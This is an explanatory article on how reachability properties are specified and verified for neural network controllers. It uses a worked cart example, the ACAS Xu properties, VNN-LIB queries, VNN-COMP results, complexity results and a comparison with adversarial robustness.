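# How reachability properties are defined for neural network controllers in closed-loop systems

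## Controllers, plants and what it means to verify them

A neural network controller is a neural network whose output steers a physical system. It takes in numbers that describe the situation, such as a car's speed and the gap to the car ahead, and outputs a command, such as an acceleration. Engineers train the network, so nobody writes down the rule it follows. Verifying the controller means proving that it, or the system it steers, meets a stated requirement in every permitted case. Many of these requirements are reachability properties, which require every input from a stated set to lead to an output in a stated set. Such a property can apply to the network alone or to the network and the physical system running together.

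Whether a system can get from one set of states to another is an old question in both computing and control. Work on systems with neural network controllers took shape around 2018. Xiang and Johnson (2018) reported in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* that they knew of no earlier method for such systems. A yearly comparison of tools began in 2019 with the *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*.

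### The network as a function

A feedforward network has no memory, so the same input always gives the same output. It is a function in the ordinary mathematical sense. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as a chain of layers, each of which turns a vector z into a new vector:

z_new = σ(W z + b)

Training sets the weight matrix W and the bias vector b. The activation function σ is fixed and simple. In much of the verification literature it is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(s) = max(0, s), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives about the smallest possible example, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), which equals 7 at x = 3 and 0 at x = −3.

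A network built from such units is piecewise linear. For each pattern of units that are on (positive input) or off, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula, which holds throughout the region where the pattern stays the same. Exact proofs are therefore possible in principle, since n units have at most 2ⁿ patterns, but they are hard because that number grows so quickly. The benchmarks in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) include aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five hidden layers of 20 ReLU units each. Those 100 units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰, which is too many to check one at a time.

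### The plant and the loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state at any moment is a list of numbers x, and an equation dx/dt = f(x, u) gives the rate at which the state changes under an action u. The controller and the plant form a closed loop, in which the state determines the action, the action changes the state, and the new state determines the next action.

Adaptive cruise control is a typical benchmark. The plant consists of two cars, and its state is the position, speed and acceleration of each. The network receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the following car's speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed. It returns an acceleration command every 0.1 s.

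That last detail matters. A network needs some time to compute its output, so Xiang and Johnson let the controller act only at sampling instants t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on. The controller reads the state at t_k, and the resulting action stays constant until t_{k+1}:

dx/dt = f(x(t), N(x(t_k))) for t_k ≤ t < t_{k+1}

This arrangement is called sample-and-hold, or "zero-order hold", as in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026). The action does not respond to the plant between readings, and the interval can be long. In the benchmarks of Sasaki and colleagues, it is 0.05 s for a single pendulum and 1 s for a docking spacecraft.

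### A loop small enough to work by hand

Picture a cart on a straight rail. Its position is x, the action u is its velocity, and the plant equation is simply

dx/dt = u

The controller reads x every 0.5 s. Since the velocity is constant in between, the position at the next reading is

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5 u(k)

This step formula is exact here, but for most plants such a formula is only an approximation, because the rate of change varies during the step even when the action stays constant.

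The controller is a network with one input, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

N(x) = ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−1 − x) − 1

Three evaluations show how it behaves.

- N(2) = ReLU(−1) − ReLU(−3) − 1 = 0 − 0 − 1 = −1
- N(0.5) = ReLU(0.5) − ReLU(−1.5) − 1 = 0.5 − 0 − 1 = −0.5
- N(−3) = ReLU(4) − ReLU(2) − 1 = 4 − 2 − 1 = 1

In general, N(x) equals −x, clipped to the range from −1 to 1. The cart heads for position 0 at full speed until it is within distance 1, then more slowly. Only three of the two units' four possible on-off patterns occur, because no x is both greater than 1 and less than −1.

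The cart may start anywhere in the initial set [1.5, 2.5]. A wall occupies the unsafe set x ≤ −0.25. The trajectory from the far end of the initial set runs as follows.

| Reading k | Time (s) | Position x(k) | Action u(k) = N(x(k)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

From there the position halves with each reading, so this cart never reaches 0 or the wall beyond it. This rules out hitting the wall for just one of infinitely many starting positions.

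### Describing sets

A tool can work only with sets that have a finite description, and the usual ones come from linear inequalities.

A box sets a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate. Liu and colleagues call it a hyperrectangle and define it by a centre c and a radius r as all x with |x − c| ≤ r, coordinate by coordinate. The cart's initial set is a one-dimensional box with centre 2 and radius 0.5. The initial box for the cruise-control benchmark puts the lead car between positions 90 and 110 and the following car between 10 and 11, with similar limits on the speeds.

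A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, that is, all x with c·x ≤ d for some fixed vector c and number d. The wall is a half-space. So is the safe region in the cruise-control benchmark, where the gap must be at least 10 plus 1.4 times the car's own speed:

x_own − x_lead + 1.4 v_own ≤ −10

No single box could express this, because the gap required depends on the speed.

A polytope is the region where finitely many half-spaces overlap. Every box is a polytope, since each of its bounds defines a half-space, but a polytope can also have slanted sides.

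The docking spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that grows with its distance from the target, and this constraint has a curved boundary that polytopes cannot represent exactly. Liu and colleagues note that a finite collection of polytopes can approximate any closed and bounded region as accurately as one likes. The approximation must be conservative, so it may only enlarge an unsafe set or shrink a safe one.

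### Properties as preconditions and postconditions

With X for the set of permitted inputs and Y for the set of acceptable outputs, Liu and colleagues state the verification problem for a network in one line:

x ∈ X ⇒ N(x) ∈ Y

The condition on the input is called the precondition and the condition on the output is called the postcondition, terms taken from program verification. Albarghouthi gives the example of a robot whose controller chooses among left, right, forward and backward. The precondition is that there is an obstacle to the robot's right, and the postcondition is that the controller does not choose right.

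A counterexample is an input that satisfies the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition. In Albarghouthi's example, a function adds 1 to its input x, the precondition is x ≤ 0.1, and the postcondition is that the result is at most 1. The input 0.1 gives 1.1, so the property is false.

For the cart, one might require that N(x) ≤ 0 for every x in [1.5, 2.5], meaning that the controller never drives the cart away from its target from a permitted start. This property holds, but it fails for the same network if the precondition is widened to [−3, 2.5], with x = −3 as a counterexample. A verified property gives no information about inputs outside its precondition, so the precondition is the first thing to read in a claimed proof.

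All of these are properties of the network alone, and *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls proving them open-loop verification. A closed-loop property has the same form, but it covers a whole run of the loop instead of a single evaluation of the network. For example, if the cart starts in [1.5, 2.5], then it stays out of x ≤ −0.25 for a stated length of time.

### Why tests cannot prove a property

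Suppose someone wants to establish by testing that N(x) ≤ 0 on [1.5, 2.5]. They try the eleven inputs 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 and so on up to 2.5, and the output is −1 every time. Now take a slightly larger network:

M(x) = N(x) + 40 ReLU(x − 1.7) − 80 ReLU(x − 1.75) + 40 ReLU(x − 1.8)

The three extra units cancel out everywhere except between 1.7 and 1.8, so M gives the same eleven results. But M(1.75) = −1 + 40 × 0.05 = 1, so the cart drives away from its target at full speed. A finer grid would detect this spike but would miss a narrower one. For any finite list of test inputs, there is a network that passes every test and still violates the property.

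Random tests can also miss the fault. M has a positive output on 5% of the interval, so twenty random tests miss it about 36% of the time. The cart has only one input, and faults can be much harder to find when there are more. With six inputs, and a fault that spans 5% of the range in each, the faulty region fills about one part in 64 million of the box. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a trained network gets them wrong, have shown that such pockets occur in practice. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), includes a benchmark of false properties whose counterexamples standard search methods struggle to find.

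A proof has to cover all the inputs at once. For N, the proof is that if x ≥ 1.5, then 1 − x and −1 − x are both negative, so both units are off and the output is −1.

Tests can refute a property, because one counterexample is enough. Deliberately searching for a counterexample is called falsification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes falsification as effective at finding bugs but says it gives weaker guarantees than verification. Many tools start with falsification. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, first simulates random runs of the loop and attempts a proof only if none violates the requirement. If a run does violate it, CORA recomputes that run with rigorous bounds, because numerical simulation has errors of its own.

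### Soundness, completeness and the three verdicts

A checking tool returns one of three verdicts: "verified" if it has proved the property, "falsified" if a counterexample refutes it, and "unknown" if the tool could not decide. Liu and colleagues call the first two "holds" and "violated", and competition files often use "unsat" and "sat". These files describe a counterexample and the tool determines whether one exists, so "unsat" means that there is none and the property is verified.

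A tool is sound if the property is true whenever the tool returns "verified". Liu and colleagues call a tool complete if it never returns "unknown" and if the property is false whenever the tool returns "violated".

Many useful tools are sound but not complete, as the cart's controller shows. Let x range over [−2, 2]. The true outputs fill [−1, 1], so the property N(x) ≤ 1 holds. One quick way to bound the output is to treat each unit separately. The first unit, ReLU(1 − x), lies in [0, 3], and the second, ReLU(−1 − x), lies in [0, 1]. Combining the extremes gives an output in [0 − 1 − 1, 3 − 0 − 1] = [−2, 2]. This interval is an over-approximation. It contains every true output, but also values that no input produces, because treating the units separately ignores their dependence on the same x. If the interval had fitted inside the acceptable set, it would have proved the property. Because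 it extends past 1, it neither proves nor disproves the property, and the result is "unknown".

Liu and colleagues' definition of soundness restricts only the verdict "holds", so a sound tool may return "violated" for a true property merely because its over-approximation is too large. A reader therefore has reason to ask for the counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) requires a tool that claims a violation to submit a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network themselves. A correct answer scores 10 points, "unknown" scores nothing and a wrong answer loses 150, which discourages guessing.

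CORA's results for 2026 include all three verdicts. It verified the single pendulum and falsified the airplane benchmark with a rigorously checked run that leaves the safe set. The docking spacecraft stayed unknown. Its simulated runs looked stable, but the computed set of possible states grew so fast that CORA could not use it to verify or falsify the benchmark.

Even a sound "verified" result is about a mathematical model. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that tools often treat a network as a function on the real numbers, whereas the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to a limited number of digits. Because of this rounding, the order of additions can change the output. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) makes the stronger argument that the full-precision model is the wrong target for verification. The difference is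 negligible for the cart, but it matters when the true output is very close to the edge of the acceptable set. A rounding error can then put the deployed network's output outside the set while the model's output stays inside.

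## Specifying an input set and an output set for the network alone

The outputs that a network N can produce from an input set X form its reachable set:

Reach(N, X) = {N(x) : x ∈ X}

For the cart's controller and positions from 0.5 to 1.5, this set is easy to find by hand. As the position x increases from 0.5 to 1, the output is −x, which falls from −0.5 to −1. The output then stays at −1 until x reaches 1.5, so Reach(N, [0.5, 1.5]) = [−1, −0.5].

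A property compares this set with an output set Y that the engineer chooses. Researchers have used "reachability" for several comparisons, and a controller can pass one and fail another.

### Inclusion, equality and existence

Inclusion, Reach(N, X) ⊆ Y, means that every permitted input gives an output in Y. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer use "reachability property" in this sense in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*. One of their examples is a network that sets an autonomous vehicle's velocity and must never command more than the vehicle's maximum physical speed. Safety requirements normally have this form, and the term "output reachability property" is best reserved for inclusion.

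Equality, Reach(N, X) = Y, also requires every output in Y to come from some permitted input. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines the verification of output reachability as checking this equality. It calls inclusion the "interval property" and requires Y to be convex, meaning that Y contains the straight line between any two of its points. It uses "reachability problem" for a different task, computing the largest or smallest value of a single output. For the cart, the largest value is −0.5 and the smallest is −1.

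Reachability is an existence property. It holds if at least one permitted input gives an output in Y. Sälzer, Alsmann and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying And Interpreting Neural Networks using Finite Automata*, call it "output reachability" and use Y for the unwanted outputs. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, instead ask whether some valid input leads to a valid output. If Y contains the acceptable outputs, a "yes" shows that one input gives an acceptable output, but other inputs may still give unacceptable ones.

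The cart separates the three statements. Here X is [0.5, 1.5] throughout.

| Output set Y | Inclusion | Equality | Existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0] | holds | fails | holds |
| [−0.6, 0] | fails | fails | holds |

In the top row, equality fails because Y contains values, such as −0.2, that no position in X produces. This is harmless because the controller doesn't need to use every action it is allowed. In the bottom row, existence holds because position 0.5 gives −0.5, which is in Y, but inclusion fails because position 1 gives −1, which is outside Y. Someone who read "reachability verified" as inclusion when the tool had established only existence would accept a controller that breaks its speed limit.

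### Turning "every input" into "some input"

Inclusion and existence are closely related. Inclusion fails exactly when some x in X has an output outside Y, so

Reach(N, X) ⊆ Y fails ⇔ some x ∈ X has N(x) in the complement of Y.

A tool can therefore prove inclusion by showing that the answer to the reachability question for the complement is "no". For Y = [−0.6, 0], the complement is everything below −0.6 and everything above 0. Here the answer is "yes", because the input x = 1 produces an output in the complement. This witness is also a counterexample to inclusion.

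The complement often has a more complicated shape than Y. If Y is a polytope with m bounding half-spaces, its complement is a union of m half-spaces, and the tool has to rule out each one. Shriver and colleagues give the example of DroNet, a network that reads a 200-by-200-pixel camera image and outputs a steering angle and a probability of collision for a drone. They require the angle to stay between -5 and 5 degrees whenever the probability is at most 0.1. The network violates this property if the probability is that low and the angle is too far left or too far right, so their method splits the property into two search problems, one for each direction.

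The boundary of Y also needs care. The property N(x) ≤ −0.5 holds on [0.5, 1.5], with equality at x = 0.5. Its negation is N(x) > −0.5. If the engineer types ≥ instead of >, the tool can return x = 0.5 as a counterexample to a true property.

### The ACAS Xu networks

One widely used set of output reachability properties is for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice for each situation in a lookup table of more than 2 GB and explored neural networks as a smaller replacement. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines ten properties for a prototype with 45 networks, which together need less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers, three times as many units as the collision-avoidance networks in Sasaki and colleagues' closed-loop benchmarks.

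Each network takes five inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- the angle to the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- the aircraft's own speed, in feet per second
- the intruder's speed, in feet per second

Angles run counterclockwise, so a positive angle to the intruder puts it on the left.

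The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Many classifiers pick the highest output, so it is easy to reverse the inequalities in these properties by mistake.

Two further quantities determine which network is used and are not inputs to it: the previous advisory, with five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, with nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. Together they give the 45 combinations. The choice of networks is therefore part of the precondition, even though it does not appear among the bounds on the inputs.

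| No. | Situation | Requirement | Networks | Result with Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Clear-of-conflict score at most 1500 | 45 | 41 verified, 4 unknown |
| 2 | Same input set as property 1 | Clear-of-conflict score not the highest | 36 | 1 verified, 35 falsified |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Not clear of conflict | 42 | all verified |
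| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | Not clear of conflict | 42 | all verified |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | verified |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear of conflict | 1 | verified |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | unknown |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | falsified |
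| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | verified |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | 1 | verified |

Properties 2 and 8 were falsified for different reasons. The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network's output differed from the lookup table's, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct this by retraining. For property 2, they decided that the behaviour was acceptable, which meant the specification was at fault. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may get a poor clear-of-conflict score even when the intruder is far away.

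### A bound on a score and a constraint on the advisory

Property 1 requires the clear-of-conflict score to be at most 1500 whenever the distance is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 km), the aircraft's own speed is at least 1145 feet per second and the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second. It does not restrict either angle.

Property 1 neither implies that the system advises clear of conflict nor follows from it, because the property bounds only that advisory's score, while the system issues whichever advisory scores lowest. If clear of conflict scores 1400 and weak left scores lowest at 1300, the property holds, but the system advises a left turn. If clear of conflict scores 1600 and every other advisory scores 1700, the system correctly advises no turn, but the property fails.

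Properties 3 and 5 do constrain the advisory. In property 3, the intruder is 1500 to 1800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and nearly head-on, with a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians. The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. For these inputs, the clear-of-conflict score must not be the lowest. In property 5, the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, 0.2 to 0.4 radians to the left, with a relative heading within about 0.005 radians of −π. The aircraft flies at 100 to 400 feet per second and the intruder at up to 400. For these inputs, the strong-right score must be the lowest.

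For property 5, the output set Y is a polytope, because it is defined by four comparisons that must all hold, one between strong right's score and each of the other scores. For property 3, only one of four comparisons has to hold, because any other advisory may beat clear of conflict. This Y is not convex, so property 3 does not fit Huang and colleagues' definition of the interval property. Property 3 is still simpler to give to a tool, because the complement of its Y is a single polytope, in which clear of conflict scores no higher than any other advisory. Property 5 needs four separate searches, one for each advisory that might beat strong right.

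### Choosing the sets

Shriver and colleagues call a property global if it covers the network's whole input domain, and local if it covers a designated region. The requirement that N(x) lies in [−1, 1] for every x is global, and the cart's controller meets it. The requirement that N(x) ≤ 0 on [1.5, 2.5] is local. With a global property, the engineer does not have to argue that the loop never leaves X, but global properties are often false or hard to prove. Property 7 covers nearly every encounter for one network, with distances from 0 to 60,760 feet and all angles, and Katz and colleagues attributed the timeout to this large domain and the particular network.

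For most purposes the input set is a box, which every tool accepts. A box needs a minimum and a maximum for each input, but several of the ACAS Xu bounds give only one of these. For property 1, the missing limits can be taken from the ranges in property 7. They are 60,760 feet for the distance, 1200 feet per second for the aircraft's own speed and 0 for the intruder's. Property 6 needs two boxes because it excludes intruders within 0.7 radians of straight ahead, which leaves separate ranges of angles on the left and right.

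A polytope is worth the extra effort when the inputs depend on one another. The cruise-control network from the earlier benchmark receives its own car's speed and the relative speed of the lead car. These add up to the lead car's speed, so a limit on that speed constrains the sum of the two inputs, which a box cannot express. A box around the same region would include pairs of readings that no real lead car could cause, and the tool might report one of them as a counterexample.

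The main choice in specifying an output set is between absolute bounds and comparisons between outputs. Absolute bounds suit an output that is itself a physical command, such as the cart's velocity, while comparisons suit scores, where only the order affects what the system does.

Some requirements need an output set that changes with the input. In one example from the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP, engineers had approximated a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway with simple linear formulas, and wanted to prove that the network stays within a stated margin of each formula. Ladner and colleagues report that the file format could not relate outputs to inputs at the time, so the engineers added connections that copy the inputs to the output layer. For the cart, we can require N(x) to lie within 0.1 of −x in the same way, by treating the pair (x, N(x)) as the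 output and letting Y be a strip in the plane.

### Writing the property in VNN-LIB

VNN-LIB is the standard language for such properties, and its current version is 2.0, which Roy and colleagues set out in May 2026. The network itself stays in a separate file in ONNX, a common format for trained networks. This is the core of a query for the cart, with X = [0.5, 1.5] and Y = [−1, 0]:

```
(declare-network cart
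  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.5))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.5))
(assert (or (< Y[0] -1.0) (> Y[0] 0.0)))
```

A complete file also starts with a line giving the version number. The first two assertions define X. The last defines the complement of Y, because a query describes a counterexample. Inclusion holds here, so a tool should return "unsat". If −1.0 were replaced with −0.6, it should return "sat" and an input such as x = 1.

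For property 3 of ACAS Xu, with clear of conflict as output 0, the output part is one conjunction:

```
(assert (and (<= Y[0] Y[1]) (<= Y[0] Y[2])
             (<= Y[0] Y[3]) (<= Y[0] Y[4])))
```

Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so different tools accepted incompatible variants of the language. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output. Version 2.0 has a grammar, a type system and an exact mathematical meaning for every query, which is whether some input makes all the assertions true. The type `real` in the example explicitly allows the tool to ignore floating-point rounding. For a result about the deployed arithmetic, the author uses a type such as `float32` instead.

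The query does not specify an ONNX file. The user pairs the two when starting the tool, so the same query can be used with all 45 ACAS Xu networks. A claimed proof is therefore incomplete unless it also identifies the network file. Roy and colleagues add that users sometimes omit the ONNX version and should record it.

### Mistakes that produce a false "verified"

The type system of version 2.0 catches errors such as a nonexistent index, but it cannot check whether the sets are the ones the engineer meant.

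An empty input set is a common error. If someone swaps the bounds and writes x ≥ 1.5 and x ≤ 0.5, no input satisfies the precondition, so the inclusion holds for any Y and the tool returns "unsat". Running the query again without the output assertions detects this error, because the tool should then return "sat" if the input set contains any point.

An output set can also be so large that the property cannot fail. Every output of the cart's controller lies in [−1, 1], so proving that the output stays within [−5, 5] gives no information about how the controller behaves near the wall. The warning sign is that the property still holds after changes that should break it, such as making X much wider or giving the network random weights. A good test is to tighten Y until the property fails. For inputs in [0.5, 1.5], the upper bound of Y can be lowered to −0.5 but no further.

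Missing normalisation is harder to spot. Engineers usually rescale inputs before training, and the property must use the same scale as the network. Suppose the cart's network had been trained on x/5 instead of x. The positions [0.5, 1.5] would then correspond to network inputs [0.1, 0.3]. If the engineer enters 0.5 and 1.5 instead, the query covers positions from 2.5 to 7.5, where the output is always −1. The tool would verify N ≤ −0.9, although the true output at position 0.5 is −0.5. The engineer can expose the error by running the network on one physical state with a known output, using the same scale as the query.

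*DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) shows the conversion for a network that classifies images of clothing. The training data have a mean of 0.2860 and a standard deviation of 0.3530, so pixel limits of 0 and 1 become about −0.81 and 2.02. Converting a distance between two images only requires dividing by 0.3530, because the mean cancels out.

A network's outputs may also be rescaled. The limit of 1500 in property 1 may then be far above any score the network can produce, in which case the property always holds. Rescaling does not affect comparisons between scores, such as those in properties 3 and 5, provided that all five scores share the same scale.

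The remaining mistake is to enter the property without negating it. With Y = [−1, 0], the engineer asserts that the output lies between −1 and 0, and the tool returns "sat" with, for example, x = 1. The network's output there is −1, which is acceptable, so x = 1 is not a counterexample. The error is more dangerous when every input violates the requirement, as with N(x) ≥ 0 on [0.5, 1.5]. The tool then returns "unsat", which the engineer reads as a proof that the requirement holds.

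Negating the output set incorrectly is just as bad. In VNN-LIB, separate assertions must all hold. If the engineer negates [−1, 0] by writing Y < −1 and Y > 0 as two assertions instead of joining them with `or`, no number satisfies both, so the tool returns "unsat" for every network. Checking a network that is known to violate the property catches both errors.

### The properties in VNN-COMP 2026

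ACAS Xu remains a benchmark in VNN-COMP. The 2026 edition applied properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and the other six properties to one network each, for a total of 186 instances, each with a 116-second limit. In 2017, Reluplex took about 2.7 hours on average for each of its 41 proofs of property 1.

Fifteen of the 186 instances are combinations of network and property that Katz and colleagues left out. They did not apply properties 3 and 4 to the networks used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds remain before loss of vertical separation. With that much time left, "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice, so a counterexample on one of those networks is not obviously a fault.

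Over all benchmarks, α,β-CROWN came first, Vibecheck second and PyRAT third. α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds on the outputs and splits the problem into smaller cases where the bounds are too loose. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. Each benchmark counts equally in the final score and many involve image classifiers, so the ranking is only a rough guide to which tool is best for a small controller.

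All benchmarks in the regular track came with a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, though some tools used version 1.0 when version 2.0 contained constructs they did not support. Two new ACAS Xu benchmarks, one on monotonicity and one on isomorphic networks, exist only in version 2.0. Checking monotonicity requires comparing two runs of the same network, for instance to check that a larger input never gives a smaller output. A single pair of sets X and Y cannot express this comparison.

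The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. In earlier editions, they accepted inputs and outputs that violated the stated constraints by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this effectively changes the sets, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026, the input had to lie exactly in X. If the output satisfied the counterexample condition only to within 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the organisers did not count the result against tools that had proved the property.

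### How hard the question is

Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that the reachability question for ReLU networks is NP-complete when linear inequalities define both sets. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. An NP-complete question is at least as hard as every other question in that class, so no algorithm can answer every instance in time polynomial in its size unless such algorithms exist for all questions in NP (P = NP).

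The result is correct, but both halves of the published proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange first set out to repair it in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) and extended the work in a 2022 article.

Katz and colleagues proposed the input x as the certificate to show that the question belongs to NP, since a verifier can run x through the network and check the output. But x is a list of real numbers, and they gave no reason why a suitable x could be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLU units are on and which are off. Once that list is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Standard results on linear programs also provide the missing limit on how many digits x needs.

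To show that the question is at least as hard as everything else in NP, Katz and colleagues translated logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle, known as 3-SAT, one has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds, where a clause is a statement such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a small piece of network computes this clause as

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

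which is 0 if all three parts are false and 1 otherwise. The network adds up the clauses, and Y requires the total to equal their number.

This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1, and linear inequalities can confine an input to the range from 0 to 1 but cannot exclude the values in between. Katz and colleagues therefore added a test for each input,

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

with a small ε. They claimed that the result lies in [0, ε] only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.2, however, both terms are 0, so x passes. In fact every x between 0 and 1 passes. Sälzer and Lange replace the test with

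ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and co-authors had also repaired this part in a later version of their own article, though not the gap about the length of x.

Sälzer and Lange prove that the question stays NP-hard even when the network has one hidden layer and one output and both sets only limit individual variables, as a box does. They show separately that it stays hard when all weights and biases come from three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. It becomes tractable if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit. The cart's two units allow at most four patterns, so four linear programs are enough to answer any such question about its network.

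These results concern the worst case, and trained networks can be much easier to verify. In the ACAS Xu experiments, Reluplex never had to nest case distinctions close to 300 deep, because fixing some units often determined many others. But difficulty also depends on how the network is written. One VNN-COMP benchmark rewrites networks, including some from ACAS Xu, into ones that compute the same outputs but make the same property harder to prove. A timeout is therefore no evidence that the property is false.

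## Telling a reachability property from robustness to adversarial examples

Many published verification results concern robustness to adversarial examples, a requirement that closely resembles output reachability. Shriver and colleagues catalogued 17 benchmarks for neural network verification and found that most consisted mainly of local robustness properties. A robust controller can still violate its requirements, so readers who see a controller described as "verified" need to know which kind of property the tool proved.

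### Adversarial examples and local robustness

Huang and colleagues define an adversarial example by comparing a network's classifications with a human's. They start with an input x that the network and the human put in the same class. An adversarial example is another input, within a small distance d of x, that the human still puts in that class but the network does not. In one of their examples, changing a single pixel makes a network classify a green traffic light as red. The definition does not require an adversary, and such an input can arise by accident.

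Humans cannot label infinitely many images, so researchers assume that every input close enough to a reference input x̂ belongs in the same class as x̂. Local robustness requires the network to give every input within distance d of x̂ the same class as x̂.

The measure of distance determines the shape of this neighbourhood. The L∞ norm, which takes the largest change in any one coordinate, gives a box. The L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, gives a polytope with slanted sides. The L2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean distance, gives a round ball, which a polytope can only approximate.

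A controller such as the cart's outputs a number, so there is no class to preserve. For this case, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, give a definition that they call standard robustness:

|x − x̂| ≤ ε ⇒ |N(x) − N(x̂)| ≤ δ

An input that moves by at most ε may change the output by at most δ. Their stricter alternative, Lipschitz robustness, ties the permitted change to the actual distance:

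|x − x̂| ≤ ε ⇒ |N(x) − N(x̂)| ≤ L |x − x̂|

A network that meets the Lipschitz version also meets the standard one with δ = Lε. The cart's controller meets the Lipschitz version with L = 1 around every position, because the commanded velocity never changes by more than the position does.

The same network can get very different results under these definitions, so calling a network robust means little without giving the formula used. Casadio and colleagues trained small classifiers on images of clothing and checked them with the verifier Marabou. The network they trained for Lipschitz robustness met the standard definition on all the test images. It met the classification version, in which every nearby image must get the correct class, on only 34% of them, and the Lipschitz definition on none. The standard and classification results can differ because a change in output smaller than δ may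 be enough to change the predicted class, and because an image that the network misclassifies from the start automatically fails the classification version.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on robust classifiers, points out that different communities use the terms "robustness", "certification" and "verification" inconsistently. It calls a classifier certifiable if a program can return, for each input, a radius within which the class cannot change. Such a certificate does not refer to any physical requirement.

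### Robustness as a special inclusion

Local robustness is an output reachability property with a particular choice of sets. For a classifier that picks the highest score, let

X = {x : ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ d}

Y_l = {y : y_l ≥ y_j for every other class j}

Huang and colleagues express robustness as Reach(N, X) ⊆ Y_l for some class l, where Y_l is the set of outputs classified as l. This set is a polytope, with one half-space for each other class. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) likewise treats L∞ robustness as a special case of input-output properties. For a numerical output, Y is the interval from N(x̂) − δ to N(x̂) + δ. A tool that can prove inclusion in these sets can therefore also prove local robustness.

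Huang and colleagues' formal definition puts "for some class l" after "for every x", so it only requires each input to have some highest-scoring class, which is true for every network. Their explanation in words has the intended order, in which one class scores highest for all the inputs. But an engineer who copied the printed formula into a query would get "verified" for any network.

The shape of the input set does not distinguish a reachability property from a robustness property, since any box becomes an L∞ ball once its sides are rescaled to equal length. For example, the cart's initial set [1.5, 2.5] is the set of all positions within 0.5 of 2.

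The shape of the output set does not reliably distinguish the two kinds of property either. Shriver and colleagues call a property "robustness" if it constrains the output class and "reachability" if it constrains the output values. They count four of the ten ACAS Xu properties (5, 6, 9 and 10) as robustness properties. But property 5 requires the network to advise strong right when an intruder approaches from the left. A network that advised strong left in all these encounters would be robust, because its output class would never change, but it would fail property 5 on every input and turn the aircraft towards the intruder. Where X and Y come from is a better way to tell the properties apart.

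### Where the sets come from and what a violation means

For robustness, the engineer defines the input set by taking an input from the training or test data and including every input within a distance small enough that the right answer should not change. For a reachability property, the input set comes from a physical description, such as all the positions from which the cart may start.

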